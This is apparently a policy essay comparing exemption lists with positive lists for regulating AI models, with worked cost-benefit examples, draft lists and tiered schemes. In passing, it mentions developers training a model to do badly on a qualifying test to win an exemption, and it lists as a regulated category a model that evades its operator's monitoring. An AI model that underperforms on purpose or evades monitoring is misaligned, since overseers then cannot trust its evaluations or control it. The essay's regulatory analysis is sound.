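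Rough guesses are still useful if officials apply the formula to separate groups of models. Suppose they guess that r is 5% for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and one in 100,000 for models trained with fewer than 10^23. With C at $1 million and H at $1 billion, officials using the formula would still regulate the large models by default and leave the small ones alone, even if each guess were wrong by a factor of ten.

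### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a regulator can review everything the law covers. Suppose the law covers 200 new models a year and the staff can complete 20 full reviews in that time. If developers have to wait for a review before releasing a model, 180 models will still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last will wait another nine years. If developers don't have to wait, only one model in ten gets a review. Assuming only a full review prevents the harm, H then falls to $100 million for the average model and the break-even chance rises to 1%.

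Each extra model also makes the others less likely to be reviewed. Suppose exemptions have cut the 200 models to 50, two of them dangerous, and reviewers pick 20 at random. On average they examine 0.8 dangerous models. Adding one harmless model lowers that average to 0.784, so they prevent about $16 million less harm, which is 16 times what it costs to regulate the extra model. If the extra model might itself be dangerous, adding it breaks even when the chance of that is a little over 4%, just above the share of dangerous models already in the pool.

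This is a strong argument against regulating by default, but it depends on reviewers choosing models at random. If reviewers can see from a one-page notice that a model only steers warehouse robots, they can put it aside in minutes.

A harmless model costs C every year until officials exempt it, and a dangerous one does harm every year until officials list it, so slow revision doesn't affect the comparison if both delays are equal. But the delays can differ. Australia took three years to exempt one gene-editing technique, whereas American officials restricted two AI models with a single letter. If an exemption takes three years and a listing takes a month, regulating by default costs $3 million per new kind of model and prevents about $83 million of harm per dangerous one, so it breaks even when a new kind has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. However, the month starts only when somebody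 notices the danger, and listing a model doesn't retrieve copies of weights that its developer has already published.

Companies lobby over both lists. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta. ComplexDiscovery reported that it asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The copy published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The letter may not be the reason, as Tech Brew suggested that the administration may want more American open models after a controversy about Chinese ones.

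Lobbyists have an easier job under a positive list, where they only have to stop officials from acting, than under an exemption list, where they have to persuade officials to act. However, a start-up with a harmless model that nobody foresaw is unlikely to have a lobbyist to seek an exemption, while large companies can comply with the default duty as they wait for one. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that badly scoped rules can entrench large providers in this way.

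A regulator's own interests can affect how it classifies risks. Black and Baldwin note that an agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage. If firms in higher categories pay higher fees, the agency may also be tempted to put more firms in them. An AI regulator funded by review fees would have a financial reason to keep its exemption list short.

Companies can also design around either list. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses the incentive to build models that fall just under a compute threshold but are no less dangerous, as Nvidia did with chips. Under an exemption list, a company would try to just qualify for an exemption, for example by training its model to do badly on the qualifying test. Kaplow suggests that some legal uncertainty may be desirable because people find it harder to evade a rule they can't predict. However,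 honest developers wouldn't be able to predict the rule either.

The lists differ most in how they treat a developer that doesn't know what its model can do. If a positive list covers models that "can find and exploit unknown software flaws", a developer that never tests for this can honestly say that it knows of no such ability. Under an exemption list that requires test results, the same developer can't claim the exemption. Regulators also hear about a new kind of model sooner under an exemption list, because the developer has to contact them.

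Kaplow writes that self-reporting of this kind tends to be efficient when the people who report can get the information much more easily than the government can. A laboratory has that advantage in learning what its model can do, but not in learning how its customers use it. This argument therefore favours exemption lists for models, but it is much weaker for the products that other companies build on them.

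### Rules written in advance and judgements made later

Economists have studied a closely related choice, between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose meaning lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose meaning judges or officials decide afterwards. His later encyclopedia entry gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply. The equivalent standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide which substances count. Several points in the analysis go back to Ehrlich and Posner (1974), *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*.

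Rules cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to study the substances first, but they are cheaper to follow and enforce, because everyone can look at the list. The government pays to write a rule once, and the savings recur each time somebody applies it, so rules suit common activities. Kaplow would write rules for dry cleaners, since there are many small ones and each would struggle to work out the dangers for itself. He would use a standard for a substance that people rarely use.

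Suppose writing a good exemption for AI models costs $2 million and assessing one model individually costs $100,000. The exemption pays for itself after 20 models. An exemption for email assistants built on small published models would cover that many within weeks, while one for models that run nuclear fusion experiments might never do so.

Both kinds of list are rules in this sense, so the theory doesn't directly favour either. It does support having some way to judge rare cases individually. An exemption list does this by sending unlisted models for assessment. A positive list on its own provides no way to assess them, although a catch-all control like the one in export law would supply a standard. Kaplow adds that timing may not be an issue for licences, because officials decide before anyone acts. The remaining choice is whether to decide for a whole class at once or for one case at a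 time.

He also criticises courts for leaving a known legal question open for years until a suitable case arrives. A commissioned study could collect far more information than one case and give people guidance sooner. The same criticism applies to a regulator that waits for an unlisted model to hurt somebody before adding it to a positive list.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for the most advanced AI, supervising developers closely and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. Its stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. OpenAI and Google can cope with that uncertainty, but a 12-person firm adapting a small model probably can't. The advice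 therefore suits the largest laboratories, and smaller firms need lists they can consult.

### The strongest case for each list

Supporters of a positive list can argue that it lets lawmakers write a rule to fit each use. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that writes children's stories raises questions about suitable content, one that drafts legal documents may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and one that helps programmers may introduce security flaws.

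A positive list also leaves most people alone. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act's lowest tier, which contains most AI, as a "broad safe harbour" that saves enforcement effort and avoids pointless restrictions. If the typical unlisted product is a spam filter or a character in a video game, r, the share of products that are dangerous, may be one in a million. Even at a cost of $10,000 per product, regulating by default would be worthwhile only if each dangerous product did more than $10 billion of harm. This matches the main idea of risk-based regulation, which Baldwin and Black (2016) summarise as focusing on the most serious risks.

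The case for an exemption list is that some of a model's dangers may be unknown. Schuett and colleagues note that abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so even the developer may not know what its model can do, and a list of dangers can include only those somebody has already thought of. They also say the choice depends on how cautious a regime is, since cautious regimes include more systems to avoid missing dangerous ones and permissive regimes include fewer.

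*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives examples of harm from AI that is far from the frontier. People use fairly ordinary image models to make fake nude pictures of others, and old AI inside banks causes recurring failures. The paper accepts that lawmakers may limit the heaviest duties to certain models, but argues that they should present this as a policy choice, not as a finding that other models can't cause systemic risk.

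Positive lists seem easier to justify for finished products, because their makers know how the products will be used and the harms mostly resemble older ones. The case for exemptions seems stronger for capable models, but it depends heavily on a low C. A default duty is hard to defend if it is expensive and exemptions take three years.

### Two draft lists

Suppose a legislature wanted a short exemption list and a short positive list for AI models. Under either list, the developer of a covered model has to test it for dangerous abilities, send the results to the regulator and wait for a review.

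The exemption schedule would cover every general-purpose or specialised model except:

1. a model that scores no higher than a named open-weight model on any test in the regulator's set, even after testers have fine-tuned it
2. a model that does one task and produces output only in a fixed form, such as a label, a score or a transcript
3. a research model that runs only on computers cut off from the internet and that nobody outside the project uses

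The positive list would cover only:

1. a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help
2. a model that can help a person without specialist training make a biological or chemical weapon
3. a model that can work alone for a day or more while evading its operator's monitoring
4. a system whose provider intends it to help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum
5. a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent

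The first exemption is the hardest to draft. If the regulator's tests measured only hacking and weapons, the exemption would cover every model that was bad at both, however good it was at something nobody had listed. The exemption schedule would then work like a positive list, so the tests also need to cover general abilities such as conversation, planning and understanding images.

The entry also says "open-weight" rather than "open source". The EU's exemption refers to free and open-source licences. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that most downloadable models don't qualify on a strict reading, which requires developers to release their data, while very capable ones may escape scrutiny on a loose reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model open-weight if people can download its weights, whether or not the training code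 and data are public, which is the right test here because a criminal needs only the weights.

Someone has to choose the reference model and replace it as open models improve. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has recommended that the government track the gap between open and proprietary models and compare the evidence with set thresholds. Export entry 4E091 would have raised its reference automatically, but it would be safer to change the reference model only after reviewing the new open model, in case that model is dangerous.

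Both drafts rely on tests, and Wang and colleagues call the relationship between measured capabilities and performance on real tasks "quite tenuous". Either list would therefore misclassify some models, even if perfectly drafted.

### Five models on two lists

Suppose five companies each release a model:

- An insurer fine-tunes a small published model to answer customers' emails. It is harmless.
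- A logistics firm trains a model that turns spoken instructions and camera images into robot movements. It is harmless, but it judges space better than the reference model.
- A start-up makes a companion chatbot that is poor at coding and unusually good at winning people's trust. Criminals use it to empty pensioners' savings accounts.
- A laboratory trains a small coding model on the answers of a much stronger one. It is close to the best at hacking.
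- A drug company makes a model that scores how poisonous a molecule is. A chemist with bad intentions can use the scores to search for deadlier poisons.

| Model | Exemption schedule | Positive list |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant (harmless) | Exempt, correctly | Free, correctly |
| Robot model (harmless) | Regulated, wrongly | Free, correctly |
| Companion (dangerous) | Regulated, correctly | Free, wrongly |
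| Coding model (dangerous) | Regulated, correctly | Regulated, if somebody tests it |
| Poison scorer (dangerous) | Exempt, wrongly | Free, wrongly |

The poison scorer is exempt under the exemption schedule because it does one task and produces a score. Whoever wrote that entry was probably thinking of spam filters. The positive list doesn't cover the scorer either, because it is useful mainly to trained chemists and the entry on weapons concerns people without training.

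Three of these five models are dangerous, far above any plausible real share, so counting the errors in the table would be misleading. For more realistic proportions, suppose 10,000 new models come out in a year, including every adapted version. Of these, 9,000 resemble the email assistant, 995 the robot model, two the companion, two the coding model and one the poison scorer. C is still $1 million and H is still $1 billion.

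| | Exemption schedule | Positive list |
|---|---|---|
| Models regulated | 999 | 2 |
| Cost of regulating them | $999 million | $2 million |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harm from those | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Total | About $2 billion | About $3 billion |

The lists treat 997 models differently, including the robot model and the companion. Two of the 997 are dangerous, or 0.2%, which is twice the break-even chance. If C were more than about $2 million, the positive list would be cheaper. If the makers of the two coding models never tested them, the positive list would miss those two as well and cost $5 billion.

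The quality of the exemptions matters more than the choice of default. Without exemptions, the regulator would cover all 10,000 models at a cost of $10 billion, and the positive list would clearly be better. The exemption schedule's good result also assumes that someone properly checks 999 models, which an office that can do 20 full reviews a year can't manage.

### A default duty in tiers

One way out is to make the default duty very light and reserve full reviews for a few models. Black and Baldwin describe four ways in which regulators commonly screen activities. They can exempt people without asking for notice, exempt them but require notice, apply general rules without notice, or require notice along with rules or a permit. A law for AI models could use several of these at once:

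| Tier | Models | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Single-task models with fixed output, contained research | Nothing |
| Notify only | Models no stronger than the open reference model | Sends one row of a spreadsheet and releases the model |
| Default | Anything that fits no other tier | Sends quick test results and waits 30 days |
| Override | Models trained for hacking or on data about poisons or dangerous microbes | Waits for a full review, even if the model also fits an easier tier |

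The override works like Part 3 of the Australian gene technology schedule. It would cover the poison scorer, but only because whoever wrote it thought of poisons. Models within an exemption stay exempt unless an override covers them, so writing a broad exemption takes the same foresight as writing a positive list.

In the example of 10,000 models, the two coding models and the poison scorer would use three of the 20 full reviews, if the quick tests reveal the coding models' skill at hacking. That leaves 17 reviews for the 997 models like the robot model and the companion. If each filing costs $20,000, those 997 filings cost about $20 million and the 17 reviews another $17 million. If officials spot one of the two companions, the other still does $1 billion of harm, for a total of about $1.04 billion. Fully regulating all 997 models would cost nearly as much and need 997 reviews. Leaving them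 unregulated would result in $2 billion of harm. At two hours per filing, reading all the filings would take one official a little more than a working year.

The assumption that officials would spot one of the two companions is weak, because a companion looks like any other chatbot in a filing. If they miss both, the scheme costs more than the positive list and prevents no harm in this group. The filing would need to include information that distinguishes a companion from other chatbots, such as its score on a test of persuasion.

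Black and Baldwin also offer a way to identify models that need no notice. They separate risks that are low by nature from risks that are low only because someone manages them well, and stable risks from those that may change or add up. A spam filter is low-risk by nature and will probably stay that way. A strong hosted model that refuses to write malicious code is low-risk only while its safeguards hold. A weak open-weight model may change when people fine-tune it, and a mediocre model may become a problem if a thousand banks rely on it. Of these four, only the spam filter should be exempt without notice.

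A light duty can turn into no supervision at all. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces British workplace law, inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years, according to figures that Black and Baldwin cite. They think random inspections can catch some offenders and, with publicity, deter others. An AI regulator might keep two of its 20 reviews for models chosen at random from the exempt and notify-only tiers. It would rarely find a problem, but developers who misdescribed their models would run some risk of being caught.

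### A positive list with a catch-all, and other mixtures

Lawmakers could instead keep the positive list and add a catch-all, as export law does. The developer of an unlisted model would then have to tell the regulator if it knew, or had reason to suspect, that the model was dangerous. The start-up behind the companion might have to report the companion once several users complained about missing savings. The harm would have begun by then, but the regulator would hear of it much sooner than with the list alone.

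A catch-all works for an exporter of pumps because the exporter can learn something useful from the customer's name and address. A developer learns about its model's abilities mainly by testing, so a catch-all without a duty to test would reward developers for not testing. If lawmakers add a duty to test every model, that becomes a default duty, and the scheme is nearly the same as the one with tiers. They would still have to decide how small a model must be to be exempt from testing.

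Training compute could set that limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what officials should scrutinize and what they can measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute as a useful pre-screen. Lawmakers could apply the tiers to models trained with more than about 10^23 operations, the European Commission's starting point for general-purpose models. They could apply a positive list with a catch-all to models trained with less. The first group would contain several hundred models, most of which would require only a notice. It would include the coding model, which falls below the 10^25 threshold.

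*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a different mixture, in which a system's minimum tier depends on the purpose for which the developer offers it. A system for general education can start in the lowest tier. A system for research or development must start at least one tier above the lowest, and one that operates autonomously or in certain sensitive fields must start at least two above the lowest. Evidence of safety then determines the conditions of access. For open-weight models, this evidence includes whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

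This sensibly separates what a system is for from what it can do. But it lets a very capable chatbot enter the lowest tier as an educational tool, and regulators must then rely on that tier's evaluations and on audits of what the developer declared. There is also no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

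*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts existing laws and policies by how they bring models into scope. One of its categories is the type of content a model produces. This is a good trigger for the positive list's entry on sexual images, because small, old models can make such images and neither compute nor general ability would identify those models.

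*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* advises lawmakers who want to cover something unusual to add an explicit provision rather than stretch the definition of a model. The companion chatbot would get its own entry, so that a court or a developer could see what the law covers and officials could later repeal that entry without changing the rest.

Any mixture also needs a rule for models already in use when officials withdraw an exemption or add an entry. Governments often let existing products continue under the old rules, as the EU will do for many high-risk systems. Kaplow argues against doing this when the product was dangerous all along, because companies that expect such relief will invest too much in risky products. If the danger comes from a change outside the product, he sees no reason to penalise companies for what they did before. The companion was dangerous from its release, so a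 new entry should cover the copies pensioners already use, at least where the start-up hosts the model itself and can switch it off.
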